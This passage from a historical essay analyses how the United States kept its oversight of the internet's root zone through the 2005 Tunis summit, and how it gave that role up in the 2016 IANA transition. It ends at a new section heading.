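Gallagher would not call this a reversal, preferring "the foundation of U.S. policy going forward". Milton Mueller, the Syracuse University professor who later co-wrote the briefing on oversight for the Tunis meeting, told the agency that it was "completely an about-face". A month later, Mueller and four other academics were a little more cautious in *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005), a paper from his group, the Internet Governance Project. They wrote that the government had been inconsistent for seven years, sometimes promising to withdraw completely and sometimes intending to keep its authority over the root. They thought the Principles at best restated the existing situation and at worst implied that it would last forever. The statement reversed the White Paper, but it described fairly accurately how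 the department had behaved since the handover date passed in 2000.

The timing made the statement more provocative. When Gallagher spoke, the WGIG had finished its discussions, holding its last meeting on 14–17 June, but governments had not yet seen its report, which was published about two weeks after the speech, in mid-July. Mueller (2005), in *US Commerce Dept drops a bombshell*, told a mailing list that day that Gallagher had repudiated the whole process "in advance". David Gross of the State Department said the announcement had nothing to do with the UN talks, and Gallagher attributed it to growing security threats and the world's increasing reliance on the internet. Gross's denial is hard to accept, since a quarter of the statement is about where governments should discuss internet governance.

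Announcing its position early made sense as a bargaining move for the United States, because governments would read the WGIG's four models already knowing that it opposed the three with an oversight council. The Internet Governance Project conceded that a poker player doesn't show his cards before the end of the hand, but it complained that American ambiguity made it hard for others to form their own positions, and that a negotiating ploy could look like bad faith.

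The US decision to keep its oversight worried critics abroad. *US Retains Control of Web, Worrying Foreign Critics* (Moore, 2005) quotes John Strand, a Danish technology consultant, who saw the decision as "an extension of American security in the aftermath of 9-11". Michael Froomkin, a University of Miami professor who helped run an ICANN watchdog site, warned that some countries had supported ICANN only because they expected it to take over the root one day. In the worst case, they might set up a rival DNS, and the same name could then lead to different sites in different countries.

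### Whether US approval made the root safer

Gallagher's (2005) evidence for the security argument was a slide comparing 2001 with 2005. It showed that daily DNS queries had risen from 3.3 billion to 13 billion, registered domain names had doubled to 76.9 million, quarterly online sales had grown from $6.9 billion to $19.1 billion, and daily virus incidents had doubled. In a speech that summer, *Internet Governance and the United Nations* (2005), Norm Coleman, a Republican senator from Minnesota, argued that terrorists were probably planning to crash the internet, so the United States needed a governance regime able to take preventive measures.

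These figures show that a failure of the DNS would have been very costly, but not that the Commerce Department's approval made a failure less likely. The department did none of the technical checks, and approving a change of servers for .br does not protect against a virus or a flood of queries. The CircleID commentator added that the government had done almost nothing to support DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that would have let resolvers detect forged DNS data.

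The Internet Governance Project also argued that American control made the DNS less secure over time. If other governments came to see the root as an American strategic asset, they would have more reason to disrupt it, or to build national systems that American users and companies could not easily reach. This political prediction is less certain than the group's narrower point that US control added no security.

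The stability argument is stronger when it is about the risk of a handover. Commerce's part in a root change was familiar and usually uneventful, while the proposed councils had no voting rules and might have left contested changes waiting for months. Even the Internet Governance Project accepted that any transition brings "short-term uncertainties, fears and risks". These risks were a good reason to refuse a transfer to a half-designed body in November 2005, but a much weaker reason to keep the role indefinitely, since the government could have spent the following years designing a better arrangement.

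### The record of restraint

Supporters of the US position challenged the other side to name an abuse. Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, told the House of Representatives that nobody had shown that a needed domain name had been withheld (Congressional Record, 16 November 2005). John Levine told a network operators' mailing list that country domains had been handled carefully to avoid antagonising governments ever since a contested change of manager for Haiti's domain in Jon Postel's time (Levine 2005, *NTIA will control the root name servers*). The CircleID commentator agreed that Washington had not altered the entries of countries with which it had been at war, but added that it could.

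This record helped the American case less than its supporters assumed. If the department had routinely approved changes, its approval was close to a formality, and the system would have lost little without it. If approval was a real safeguard, it also gave the United States real power over other countries' domains, as critics said. The best answer is that the United States held the position to keep anyone worse from taking it. Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat, came close to this argument when she described American policy towards the internet as "benign neglect", and Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, argued that the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and a free press made the United States the right guardian. Critics could reply that the Commerce Department had asked ICANN that August to postpone the .xxx domain.

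In its official comments on the WGIG report, the United States (2005) pointed to 103 root servers, counting copies, the vast majority of them abroad, as proof that the internet's core resources were not centralised in one country. But every copy publishes the same file, and the United States did not mention who approved changes to it. It also cited the distribution of the older type of internet addresses (IPv4) as a sign of internationalisation, although its figures showed that Africa had received 1% of them and North America 32%.

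### Fear of a UN body

Coleman was leading a Senate investigation into the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, and he used it to argue that UN management was "at best incompetent and at worst corrupt". He also doubted that the UN bureaucracy could work at "Net speed". In the House, Chris Cannon of Utah warned against leaving the electronic economy to a tie-breaking vote by Kim Jong-Il, and John Doolittle of California read out words that caused trouble for internet users in China, including "democracy", "Falun Gong" and "Tiananmen".

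Doolittle's list is good evidence of how the Chinese government treated its own users. Like other warnings about censorship, it is a much stronger argument against the wide remit of model 1 than against transferring the power to approve root changes.

The objection about speed also depends on which decisions the council would have taken. Bret Fausett, a member of the ICANN committee that represents ordinary users, told Wagner (2005), in *U.N. Management of Internet 'Unacceptable'*, that he could not imagine convening the world's governments to approve the transfer of a domain name from one registrar to another. None of the four models required this, but the Commerce Department insisted on approving routine root changes. The worry was sound for contested decisions, such as a new top-level domain. Forty WGIG members had failed to choose among the four models, and a council of governments would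 have had to settle much more specific disputes.

The Internet Governance Project shared much of this worry, and described vetoes and second-guessing by a council of governments as "top-down interference". But it also thought no single government could be trusted to oversee ICANN without favoring its own interests. It wanted governments to agree on clear limits to ICANN's powers, enforced by rules or courts. Nobody in the House debate considered such an arrangement. Speakers compared American supervision with UN control, and Fred Upton, the Michigan Republican who managed the resolution, even called the existing system "nongovernmental".

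### Congress

Congress took up the issue in October. On the 17th, Coleman introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 273* (2005), which urged the president to oppose any transfer of control to the United Nations or another international body. Its preamble states that the European Union had proposed giving the United Nations control, although the European text named no such body. Internet News' *House Backs U.S. ICANN Stand* reported that Joe Barton and John Dingell, the House Commerce Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, had written to the administration in support of the "historic role". The chairs of the Congressional Internet Caucus wrote to President Bush on 24 October.

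Doolittle's resolution, *H. Con. Res. 268*, reached the floor of the U.S. House of Representatives on 16 November. It endorsed the June Principles as an appropriate framework "at the present time", and stated that the authoritative root zone server should stay in the United States and that the Commerce Department should keep its oversight of ICANN. It passed by 423 votes to 0, with ten members not voting. The Congressional Record lists both Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist independent, in favour.

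The resolution had no legal force, and the vote came too late to help the American negotiators, who had reached a deal in Tunis the previous evening. Several speakers congratulated them on it. The letters and resolutions of October mattered more because they let the delegation tell other governments that Congress would resist a concession. That resistance was a serious obstacle if, as Mueller and colleagues suspected, the executive branch needed Congress's consent to give up its authority over the root.

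Members' reasons for support varied. Cannon talked about online retailers in Utah, and others feared that the United Nations would tax the internet. Madeleine Bordallo, the delegate from Guam, said that some American websites blocked Guam's residents because the island received its internet addresses from the Asia-Pacific registry rather than the North American one. She supported continued Commerce oversight, hoping the department's attention would get this resolved "in a manner favorable to my constituents". Her complaint was fair, but a Brazilian or Indian delegate could have quoted her remark as evidence that the department served Americans first.

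### ICANN, engineers and business

ICANN's leaders defended the corporation rather than the Commerce Department's veto. Its president, Paul Twomey, told Information Today (*WSIS Still Clouded by Governance Debates*, 2005) that ICANN's task was to provide "a single, stable Internet" and that some governments wanted to restrict content, which was not part of its work. He also noted that former US commerce secretaries wanted government out of the business. ICANN had reason to want that independence, but the alternative being pressed at the summit was supervision by dozens of governments, and a single, mostly inattentive department was easier to accept than that.

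Many engineers also cared more about keeping governments out than about preserving Washington's role. The Internet Society, the membership body that houses the main standards groups, surveyed its members after the WGIG report appeared. Its *Realizing the Goals of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2005) reports strong opposition to all four models. Less than 40% of respondents supported even model 2, which would have created no oversight body. Just over 350 of more than 20,000 members chose to respond, so the results reflect the views of the most engaged members and are weak evidence of what the rest thought.

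The society argued that a new authority over the root server system could become a single point of failure or a target for capture. This is a good argument for leaving the twelve operators independent, but not for the Commerce Department's approval of the root zone file, which was already a single point that one government had captured. The society also doubted that a farmer in central Africa cared where ICANN was incorporated, and thought such people cared more about the price of access. Boucher made the same point in the House. But in its comments on the WGIG report, the US government refused to reopen the connection charges that poorer countries complained about, insisting that they remain a matter for private commercial negotiation.

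Business groups wanted predictability. The CCBI (2005), which represented companies at the summit, credited the private sector with keeping the internet stable and secure, and concluded that the status quo already met the summit's principles. Just before the summit, it told governments that an intergovernmental body would "create uncertainty and hinder innovation", according to ICC's *Business opposed to proposed models of internet governance* (2005). In comments compiled by the WSIS Executive Secretariat, the British telecoms company BT wanted proof that something was broken before anyone added "cumbersome governance", and the American trade association ITAA wanted existing organisations to improve before governments created new ones.

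European telecoms operators were the exception on American control. Their association, ETNO (2005), rejected all four WGIG models and wanted to keep ICANN and its advisory committee of governments, as the Americans did. But it proposed replacing the US government's oversight with a simple audit.

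## How the Tunis compromise was reached

The third preparatory meeting ended in Geneva on 30 September 2005 without agreement on oversight. That day Masood Khan, the Pakistani ambassador who chaired the internet governance talks, circulated an informal paper, *Chair's "Food for Thought" (Section Five)* (WSIS, 2005), to try to reconcile the rival proposals. He adopted most of the European Union's new cooperation model, including a say for governments in root zone procedures. He also suggested that, after a transition, governments should consider an Inter-Governmental Council to oversee domain names and addresses.

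American diplomats rejected the European proposal as a basis for talks. In a cable that Scoop published as *WSIS PrepCom III Meets in Geneva; Leaves Key Issues Unresolved*, they called it a "surprise move" and noted that Iran, Cuba, Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia had promptly supported it. They said it would hand much of the internet's management to an intergovernmental body, though the European text had not named one. They were more interested in an Argentine alternative, backed by Canada, New Zealand, Singapore and Mexico, that would strengthen existing institutions and create a forum to discuss public policy. The eventual deal looked a lot like the Argentine proposal, apart from one phrase.

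### The Rice letter

On 7 November, nine days before the summit, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, whose government held the EU presidency. They argued that the internet had grown because it was decentralised and that "burdensome, bureaucratic oversight" would hold it back. They restated the American role in authorising changes to the root. They regretted the new cooperation model, which they took to be a new structure of intergovernmental control, and asked the Union to reconsider.

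Kieren McCarthy, a reporter for the technology site The Register, published the full text of the letter on 2 December. He wrote in *Read the letter that won the internet governance battle* (McCarthy, 2005) that European diplomats had privately admitted the letter had a significant effect, and that the Union never raised its intergovernmental proposal again.

David Hendon, the British civil servant who negotiated for the EU, later said in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that the letter had "no impact at all" on the negotiators, and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. On the night of the deal, though, he had told McCarthy (2005), in *US wins Net governance battle*, that the British position was pretty much set before the letter came, but that the letter might well have affected other EU members.

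The two statements are mostly consistent, because the denial covers the negotiators and the British government but not the other 24 governments. McCarthy's second point is only half right. On the first Monday in Tunis, Britain no longer pressed for an intergovernmental body, but it was still proposing a "new cooperation model building on existing structures" on the Union's behalf. The dates are also inconclusive. COREPER, the committee of EU member states' ambassadors, adopted its conclusions on 9 November, two days after the letter. Hendon found that they gave his delegation some latitude, and the European Commission's *Towards a Global Partnership in the Information Society* (2006) cites them for the view that cooperation should be light and efficient. Two days was enough time for a letter to strengthen some ambassadors' resolve, but probably not to change a policy that 25 governments had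 been arguing about since 2003.

Mueller (2005), in *Condi letter*, thought that McCarthy had overstated the case, because Mueller found no argument in the letter that was missing from the June Principles or the exchanges at the summit. He was right about the content. But a letter can also matter because of who signs it, and two cabinet members had now told the Union that they considered a negotiation among telecoms officials to be a matter between allies. The letter probably made an EU retreat easier to justify in some capitals. There is no good evidence that it caused the retreat, which the Union's own divisions would have made likely anyway.

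### Sunday and Monday

Delegates reconvened outside Tunis on Sunday 13 November, in a conference centre that was still under construction. Khan reminded them that they worked by consensus and had about 13 hours to negotiate, according to Shears's report for the Internet Society, *Update from WSIS PrepCom in Tunis* (2005). He asked Canada and a small group of countries to list what everyone could accept.

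Late that night about 100 people agreed on ten points, which APC, a network of civil society groups, published. In the fifth, they acknowledged countries' "legitimate interests" in decisions about their own domains. In the tenth, they recognised that governments needed to be able to carry out their roles in international public policy for the internet "on an equal footing", but not in its daily technical operation. That sentence appears almost word for word in the final text. Monday's argument was about what would enable governments to act on an equal footing.

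Jette Madsen took notes on the morning session for civil society groups (Madsen, 2005, *SubCommittee A, 13 Nov*; the date in the title is wrong). Saudi Arabia wanted to add a "new cooperation model" to the tenth point, and South Africa an "oversight mechanism" to the fifth. The American delegates refused both. When Khan asked whether there should be no oversight, they said none was needed, because governments could already work through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Brazil's delegates replied that they wanted "a GAC without the A". Britain, speaking for the European Union, suggested replacing "oversight" with an "improved" mechanism, then with a "flexible" one, and finally offered to find other words for the new cooperation model too.

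At lunch Hendon chaired a "somewhat despairing" meeting of the EU delegates. Most of them by then preferred to leave the internet to organisations outside government control, so long as governments got a way to protect their legitimate policy interests. Others still wanted an intergovernmental structure. After half an hour he told them he could see no way forward and they needed a fall-back plan. His minister was about to fly to Tunis to sign a document that still lacked its central part.

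As the room emptied, Hendon decided that the only chance was to use language "that no country currently owned" and that different people could interpret differently. If the summit started a real process of change, he thought, governments might set aside formal oversight for the time being. He asked a colleague, Martin Boyle, to draft half a page with three points:

1. Governments must be able to influence matters that were properly their policy concern.
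2. The organisations running essential parts of the internet should create the means for this.
3. A forum, which the WGIG had already recommended, would let companies and civil society debate the issues with governments.

For the first two, Hendon dictated the term "enhanced cooperation", which he did not remember anyone using recently in the talks. Boyle cleared the draft with the camps inside the Union and took it to the American delegation, who indicated that they could "possibly agree". Hendon then needed somebody from the other side. Raúl Echeberría, a Uruguayan he knew from the WGIG, took the draft to the Brazilians, the informal spokesmen for the countries that wanted intergovernmental control, and returned with the same answer.

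Khan had Hendon present the text after the coffee break. When the technicians could not get it onto the screen, Hendon warned the room that nobody was going to like the compromise and added, "Even the computer doesn't like the compromise!" He then read it aloud twice. A drafting group under Frederic Riehl of Switzerland spent a couple of hours amending it, and Khan compared the result to a Christmas tree on which everyone had hung a favourite decoration.

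### Where the phrase came from

Hendon wrote his account years later and partly from memory (he mistakenly calls Straw the home secretary), and the records of that Monday don't quite match it. After the morning session, Khan prepared a new paper, WSIS's *Chair's Paper (Section Five)* (2005), which dropped the council and changed the tenth point to a "need for enhanced cooperation in the future, building on existing structures". According to Madsen's *SubCommittee A, 14 Nov* (2005), delegates gave this paper its first reading between 4 and 7 p.m., and during that session Britain announced that the Union would later propose an amendment to the same paragraph. The phrase was therefore in Khan's text before the Union tabled its amendment. Hendon had spoken to Khan earlier that afternoon, and Khan may have adopted his wording, though somebody else could have suggested it.

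The evidence for the rest of the European contribution is better. APC reported on Tuesday that the Union wanted the cooperation to include globally applicable principles on "critical internet resources", meaning mainly names, numbers and the root, and wanted the process to start by the end of March 2006. Both ideas are in the final text.

Writing in CircleID, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who spoke for the civil society caucus in Tunis, traced the phrase to EU treaties. There it refers to some member states going further together than the rest, as in the Schengen area, where some members removed travel restrictions among themselves. An EU official would have known the term, so Hendon could have borrowed it and still been right that nobody in the talks had a claim to it. The treaty sense was awkward because it describes a group that moves ahead without its most reluctant member. On a mailing list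 in 2016, Gordon recalled that for some Europeans the term did mean states cooperating independently of the United States. In the same exchange, Richard Hill, who had worked in the summit's secretariat, remembered it as a euphemism for ending unilateral American control.

Few of the challengers were enthusiastic on Monday afternoon. Switzerland called the phrase an acceptable compromise. China's delegates found it "too weak" and wanted immediate action, while South Africa's wanted a body that could make decisions. Khan answered that his draft did not mention decisions because delegates had not agreed on any.

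### Tuesday

Khan told the delegates on Tuesday morning that they had six hours left. According to Madsen (2005), in *SubCommittee A, 15 Nov*, he thought they could give up at noon, split into small groups, or accept that success did not mean seeing their own views in the text, and he preferred the last option. Ghana complained on behalf of the African Group that small delegations had been unable to follow the parallel drafting groups. The complaint was fair, because the poorer countries that had most wanted a wide agenda had the fewest people to defend it.

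The document went through several more versions. Late in the negotiations, governments were still arguing about who should start the enhanced cooperation. According to APC, Saudi Arabia, Iran and China wanted the UN Secretary-General to lead it, whereas the United States and Australia wanted "relevant international organisations", which nobody identified. They agreed that the Secretary-General would start it with those organisations. Khan's final draft, WSIS's *Internet Governance (section five)* (2005), contains no bracketed text.

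The delegates reached agreement between about 10 and 10.30 that evening (reports differ on the time) and gave Khan a standing ovation. Hendon remembers Iran as the last country to withdraw its reservation. Some ministers were already on their way, and the summit opened the next morning.

### What governments agreed

Heads of state and ministers adopted the compromise in WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, which is not legally binding. A version of WSIS's *Chair's Paper (Section Five)* (2005) from earlier on Tuesday still had the competing wordings side by side, so readers can see what each camp gave up.

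| Question | Stronger wording in the draft | Weaker wording in the draft | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework change? | Start a process towards a "new" governance mechanism | "Ongoing evolution of the existing framework" | "Initiate, and reinforce, as appropriate" a process that "could envisage" new mechanisms "where justified" |
| Are governments equal? | All governments "have an equal role" | They "should have an equal role" | "Should have" |
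| What will help them? | Enhanced cooperation and a "new cooperation model" | "Enhanced cooperation in the future" | "Enhanced cooperation in the future" |
| What happens to critical internet resources? | "Discussion and decisions" | Globally applicable principles | Globally applicable principles |
| Must it build on existing structures? | No such condition | "Building on existing structures" | No such condition |

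The challengers lost the new model and the decisions, and the American side lost the explicit tie to existing structures.

Both camps could point to other parts of the text in support of their positions. Paragraph 35, which repeats the substance of the Geneva text, makes policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States", which China and Iran could cite. It also gives intergovernmental organisations only a "facilitating role", which opponents of a UN council could use. In paragraph 55, governments recognised that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively", with companies leading daily operations, but in paragraph 60 they agreed that current mechanisms did not adequately address many policy issues.

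The clearest gain for countries worried that their domains could be deleted is paragraph 63, where governments agreed that "countries should not be involved in decisions regarding another country's" domain. Britain had suggested that sentence on Monday, and Singapore had worked it into a fuller draft. Taken literally, it means the Commerce Department should not approve changes to .br or .sy. But it would also have stopped a council of governments from ruling on the handover of a country's domain, a role Iran had proposed for such a council. The United States had already accepted in June that governments had legitimate interests in their countries' domains, and nothing in the paragraph required it to change a procedure. Governments promised a "flexible and improved framework and mechanisms" but did not name one.

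Paragraphs 68 to 71 deal with the wider question. In paragraph 68 the governments at Tunis recognised that all governments should have an equal role, and in 69 that enhanced cooperation was needed to let them carry it out. They excluded daily technical and operational matters, but only those "that do not impact on international public policy issues". That qualification, which is absent from the earlier European draft, helps the challengers. They could argue that adding a country to the root or deleting one is an operational matter with an obvious impact on policy. An American official could answer that approving a change of servers has no such impact. The text provides no way to decide between these arguments.

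Paragraph 70 limits the output to principles. Governments only "call upon" the organisations responsible for essential tasks to help create an environment in which such principles could develop. Those organisations must have included ICANN, but the name does not appear. An early draft referred to "issues dealt with by ICANN", and Brazil asked Khan to delete those words.

In paragraph 71, governments did not resolve their argument about who should start the process. Under its first sentence, the Secretary-General is to start "the process", involving all relevant organisations, by the end of the first quarter of 2006. Under the next, relevant organisations "should commence a process". The text can be read as calling for a single UN-led process or several separate ones, including whatever ICANN chose to do with its own advisory committee. Governments also left open what enhanced cooperation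 was, when it would be complete and whether anyone had to follow its principles.

The internet governance paragraphs agreed at Tunis changed nothing about the root and did not mention the root zone file or the Commerce Department. After the summit, a registry that wanted new servers still needed the department's approval, and all of Washington's agreements with ICANN and VeriSign remained in force.

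### The Internet Governance Forum

The compromise created one new institution, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual discussion meeting. Willie Currie of APC credited the forum to civil society's work in the WGIG, and recalled that the United States, companies and the Internet Society had opposed such a forum from the start. By November most delegations accepted the idea but argued over the forum's powers and who would host it.

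The American, Australian and Canadian delegates wanted the Internet Society to convene the forum, which would have kept the United Nations out. Russia wanted the International Telecommunication Union to convene it. Australia also objected to the word "governance" in the forum's name because it suggested decisions, and proposed "Internet Dialogue Forum" instead. When Algeria proposed giving the forum an oversight function, the Americans retaliated by putting the Secretary-General's role in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed, and refused to remove them until the oversight paragraph was deleted. Brazil proposed that the Secretary-General should simply convene the first meeting, and on that basis Khan got both sides to a conditional agreement on Tuesday.

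Under paragraph 72 the forum may discuss public policy, including critical internet resources, and "where appropriate, make recommendations", so governments could raise the root there every year. Under paragraph 77 it has "no oversight function", replaces no existing organisation and is "non-binding". The Secretary-General was to review within five years whether it should continue, and Greece offered to host the first meeting. Both sides accepted these terms, although the Americans had not wanted a UN forum and the challengers had sought one with much more power.

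### Why the United States kept its role

McCarthy, in his report on the night of the deal, attributed the result to American lobbying of governments, technology companies and the press. Kleinwächter, writing in CircleID, emphasised diplomatic ambiguity. He saw no middle ground between the two positions, so he thought the only way to save the summit was to agree to disagree in language broad enough for both. Hendon adds the deadline and the divisions within the European Union. These accounts explain different things, so they don't directly compete.

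The root stayed where it was mainly because no one could force a transfer. The Commerce Department's authority rested on contracts with American companies, which governments could not amend by agreeing on a non-binding text. If the talks had collapsed, the department would have gone on approving changes the next day, while Brazil and China would have got no forum, no sentence on country-code domains and no promise of an equal footing. Because only the United States could wait, its refusal on Monday morning would have been credible even without any lobbying.

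The deadline and the vague wording better explain why there was an agreement at all. The talks moved far more in the last 36 hours than in the previous two years, and Hendon noticed a new willingness to compromise only on Tuesday. The Americans also had a reason to avoid an open breakdown with their European allies, and they gave up little by making the concessions. The vague wording let Brazil's delegates and the Americans accept the same half page within hours.

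The Union's divisions explain when the challengers retreated. In September the challengers had the richest group of American allies more or less on their side, but by Monday lunchtime that group could not agree on what it wanted. American pressure may have widened the split, but the split began before the letter, since Hendon describes EU officials struggling to find a common position from late 2003. I think a united Union would have been unlikely to win a transfer, because it had no more hold over the contracts than Brazil did. It might have won a date for the transition, or a named body to carry it out.

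### Two declarations of victory

Michael Gallagher, the NTIA head who had announced the June Principles, said, "The Internet lives to innovate for another day" (Associated Press, quoted in RFE/RL 2005). McCarthy predicted that David Gross would be jubilant, the Union resigned and Brazil depressed.

The European Commission gave a different account in its press release, which Scoop's *Internet* reproduces. It said the compromise was "based largely on EU proposals" and would lead to a "progressive internationalisation" of internet governance. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, attributed the result to the Union having spoken "with one voice", but Hendon's recollection of Monday's lunch contradicts this. A Commission spokesman, Martin Selmayr, claimed the forum and the sentence on country-code domains as European successes, according to LJWorld's *Tech summit ends with Internet control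 in question*. That was reasonable for the sentence, which Britain had proposed, but many parties had a part in creating the forum.

On Tuesday afternoon, before the deal was done, Yoshio Utsumi, head of the International Telecommunication Union, told reporters that no one country could make arbitrary decisions about the internet any more. This was wrong about the root. By the end of the week he told the press that "we haven't resolved everything".

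Others thought the challengers had lost. Toros (2005), in *WSIS*, described the result as a setback for developing countries and their civil society allies. An EU source quoted in DW's *EU Pleased With Internet Agreement* (2005) conceded that nobody was immediately challenging American oversight, but insisted that Washington was now "under obligation to negotiate" about the future of that oversight. The text contains no such obligation, unless enhanced cooperation counts as one. Mueller expected the debate to run for another five years, with a short-term American victory followed by a "war of attrition" that would gradually wear down the US position.

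In April 2006 the European Commission officially acknowledged the disagreement over what governments had signed. It called the summit a success for the Union, described enhanced cooperation as one of the most difficult issues in the Tunis Agenda, and said the United States "seems to have a narrower interpretation" of the consensus.

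## Why the United States gave up its role in 2016

The argument over American oversight lasted almost eleven years after Tunis, though Mueller had expected it to last five. During the first eight years, the Commerce Department loosened its supervision of ICANN but kept approving every change to the root zone. In March 2014 it offered to give up the approval role, provided that no government or group of governments took it over, and it did so in October 2016.

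### Two looser agreements

The memorandum through which the US Department of Commerce supervised ICANN was due to expire on 30 September 2006. NTIA asked for comments, received more than 700, and then agreed a three-year successor with ICANN, the Joint Project Agreement. The old memorandum had set tasks for ICANN, but under the new agreement ICANN would carry out responsibilities that its own board had adopted a few days earlier, and report on them every year (US Department of Commerce, 2006). ICANN's president, Twomey (2006), called this a major step forward because the department would no longer prescribe ICANN's work.

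In *Another View of the New ICANN-DoC Agreement*, Mueller called the change "cosmetic", and he was mostly right. The Commerce Department kept regular meetings with ICANN's managers, a midterm review and an end date in September 2009, when it could again ask for something in return for renewal.

The next agreement, ICANN's *Affirmation of Commitments* (2009), changed more. It dropped the end date and let either side leave with 120 days' notice. The department also gave up judging ICANN's progress by itself. Instead, teams of volunteers would review accountability, security and the public records of who owns domain names at least every three years, and competition on a separate schedule that depended on when new top-level domains opened. The head of NTIA had a seat on the accountability team, alongside the chairs of ICANN's board and of the GAC, its advisory committee of governments. In return,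 ICANN promised to remain a non-profit with its headquarters in the United States.

The parties added that nothing in the Affirmation should be read as "control by any one entity". That was a fair description of the Affirmation, but power over the root depended on the IANA contract and the agreement with VeriSign, and the Affirmation affected neither. In July 2012 NTIA awarded the IANA contract to ICANN again, this time after an open competition, for three years with options that could extend it to September 2019. A registry that wanted new servers still had to wait for the Commerce Department's approval, seven years after Tunis.

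### The offer of March 2014

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to hand over its role to "the global multistakeholder community", and asked ICANN to bring people together to write a plan. The plan had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, satisfy the users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement. It dropped the main commitment of its June 2005 Principles, which was to keep authorising root changes, but it still objected to a UN body taking over, as it had in 2005.

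ICANN was an awkward choice to run the process, since the plan would decide who could discipline ICANN. At its London meeting that summer, the groups that make policy for generic domains such as .com issued their first joint statement, which asked for a way to hold ICANN's board to account once NTIA gave up its role. ICANN's community then set up a working group on accountability alongside the one on the root. *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (Drazek, Carter and colleagues, 2022), a review by people who took part, says the group tested its proposals against 38 imagined crises, including insolvency, a hostile court ruling and capture by governments.

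The transition took longer than planned. In August 2015 NTIA extended the IANA contract by a year, to 30 September 2016, and reserved the right to extend it for three more, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. The final plan went to Washington in March 2016. Lawrence Strickling, who ran NTIA, said the plan had taken more than 26,000 working hours and 600 meetings and calls.

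### What replaced American approval

The procedure for changing a country's servers became one step shorter, because the change no longer needs a government's approval. The domain's manager now applies to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a new affiliate of ICANN that does the IANA work under contract. PTI's staff check the request and send it to VeriSign, which edits the root zone file and publishes it. ICANN and VeriSign ran the new system beside the old one for 90 days to check that both produced identical files.

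The separate affiliate, PTI, makes it easier to take the work away from ICANN. Because PTI has its own contract and reviews, ICANN's community can start a process that may end in moving the functions elsewhere. VeriSign's new eight-year contract with ICANN similarly allowed the community, after three years, to require ICANN to find another company to maintain the root zone.

The community also gained powers over ICANN's board, shared among five groups: the regional address registries, the managers of country-code domains, the generic-domain groups, a committee for ordinary users, and the GAC. Together they form the "Empowered Community", an association under California law, so that they can enforce their rights in court. They can reject ICANN's budget and bylaw changes, inspect its records, remove individual directors or the whole board, and take a decision to independent review. The number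 of groups that must agree depends on the power, and three are enough to challenge a board decision.

By September 2022 the Empowered Community had not used any of these powers. Drazek and colleagues take this as a sign that the board behaves because it knows the powers exist. They may be right, but the powers could also have gone unused because they are too cumbersome, and several of the review's contributors had helped to design the system.

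Strickling (2016), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, set out the limits on governments:

- Government officials still cannot be voting members of the board.
- The GAC still only advises. The board needs 60% of its votes to reject the committee's consensus advice, up from 50%, but advice counts as consensus only if no government formally objects.
- The GAC cannot use the community's powers alone, and it has no part in them at all when the dispute is about how the board treated its own advice.

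Under the second rule, any member, including the United States, can still stop the committee from reaching a consensus. Brazil had asked in Tunis for "a GAC without the A", meaning a committee that was more than advisory. The committee became slightly harder to overrule but remained advisory.

### The fight in Congress and the courts

Opposition in 2014 extended beyond Republicans. According to OXIL, Bill Clinton, whose administration had started the process, expressed strong reservations within days and linked American control of domain names to freedom on the internet. Many members of Congress would accept the plan as long as no other government took over. But Congress also barred NTIA, in the spending laws for fiscal years 2015 and 2016, from using its funds to give up the role. Kehl (2015), speaking for a group of civil society organisations, told a House committee that delay would weaken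 America's ability to protect internet freedom.

The argument became fiercer as the date approached. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called a hearing on 14 September 2016, and opponents warned that Russia and China would be able to censor the internet worldwide. Stephen Miller, then an aide to Donald Trump's campaign, predicted that "Internet freedom will be lost for good" (quoted in Raustiala). Strickling answered that nobody had plausibly explained how this could happen. He argued that the contract covered only technical record-keeping and gave NTIA no means of protecting anyone's speech. Mueller pointed out that the Commerce Department had refused when digital rights advocates asked it to write free-expression protections into its arrangements with ICANN.

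The contract did not prevent censorship, since a country that wants to censor does so on its own networks. Lawrence Strickling, who led NTIA, also called the agency's role "clerical", involving no discretion or judgment. If that was accurate, it is hard to explain why the United States refused to give up the role in 2005 and lost goodwill over it for a decade.

Cruz and his allies failed to get a new ban into the stopgap spending law that Congress passed at the end of September, and the old ban ended with the fiscal year. The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued in federal court in Galveston, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had concluded on 12 September that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. The judge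 refused to block the transfer, and the IANA contract expired on 1 October.

American approval of root changes lasted a few weeks longer. Mueller and colleagues had argued in 2005 that the power ran through VeriSign and not ICANN, and this turned out to matter. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016) dates the release of VeriSign from its duty to seek approval to 20 October. Only then did the department regard the privatisation as complete. All four of the means of control that Mueller and colleagues had listed were then gone or in other hands:

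| Means of US control in 2005 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Memorandum with ICANN | The 2009 Affirmation took its place, and ICANN later wrote the Affirmation's reviews into its bylaws |
| IANA contract | It expired on 1 October 2016, and PTI took over the work |
| VeriSign's work on the root zone under its US agreement | VeriSign now does this work under a contract with ICANN, in force from 24 October 2016 |
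| "Policy authority" over changes to the root zone | NTIA gave it up on 20 October 2016 by amending its agreement with VeriSign |

Mueller and colleagues had also suspected that the executive branch could not give up the last of these without Congress, but an amendment to a contract was enough.

### Why 2014

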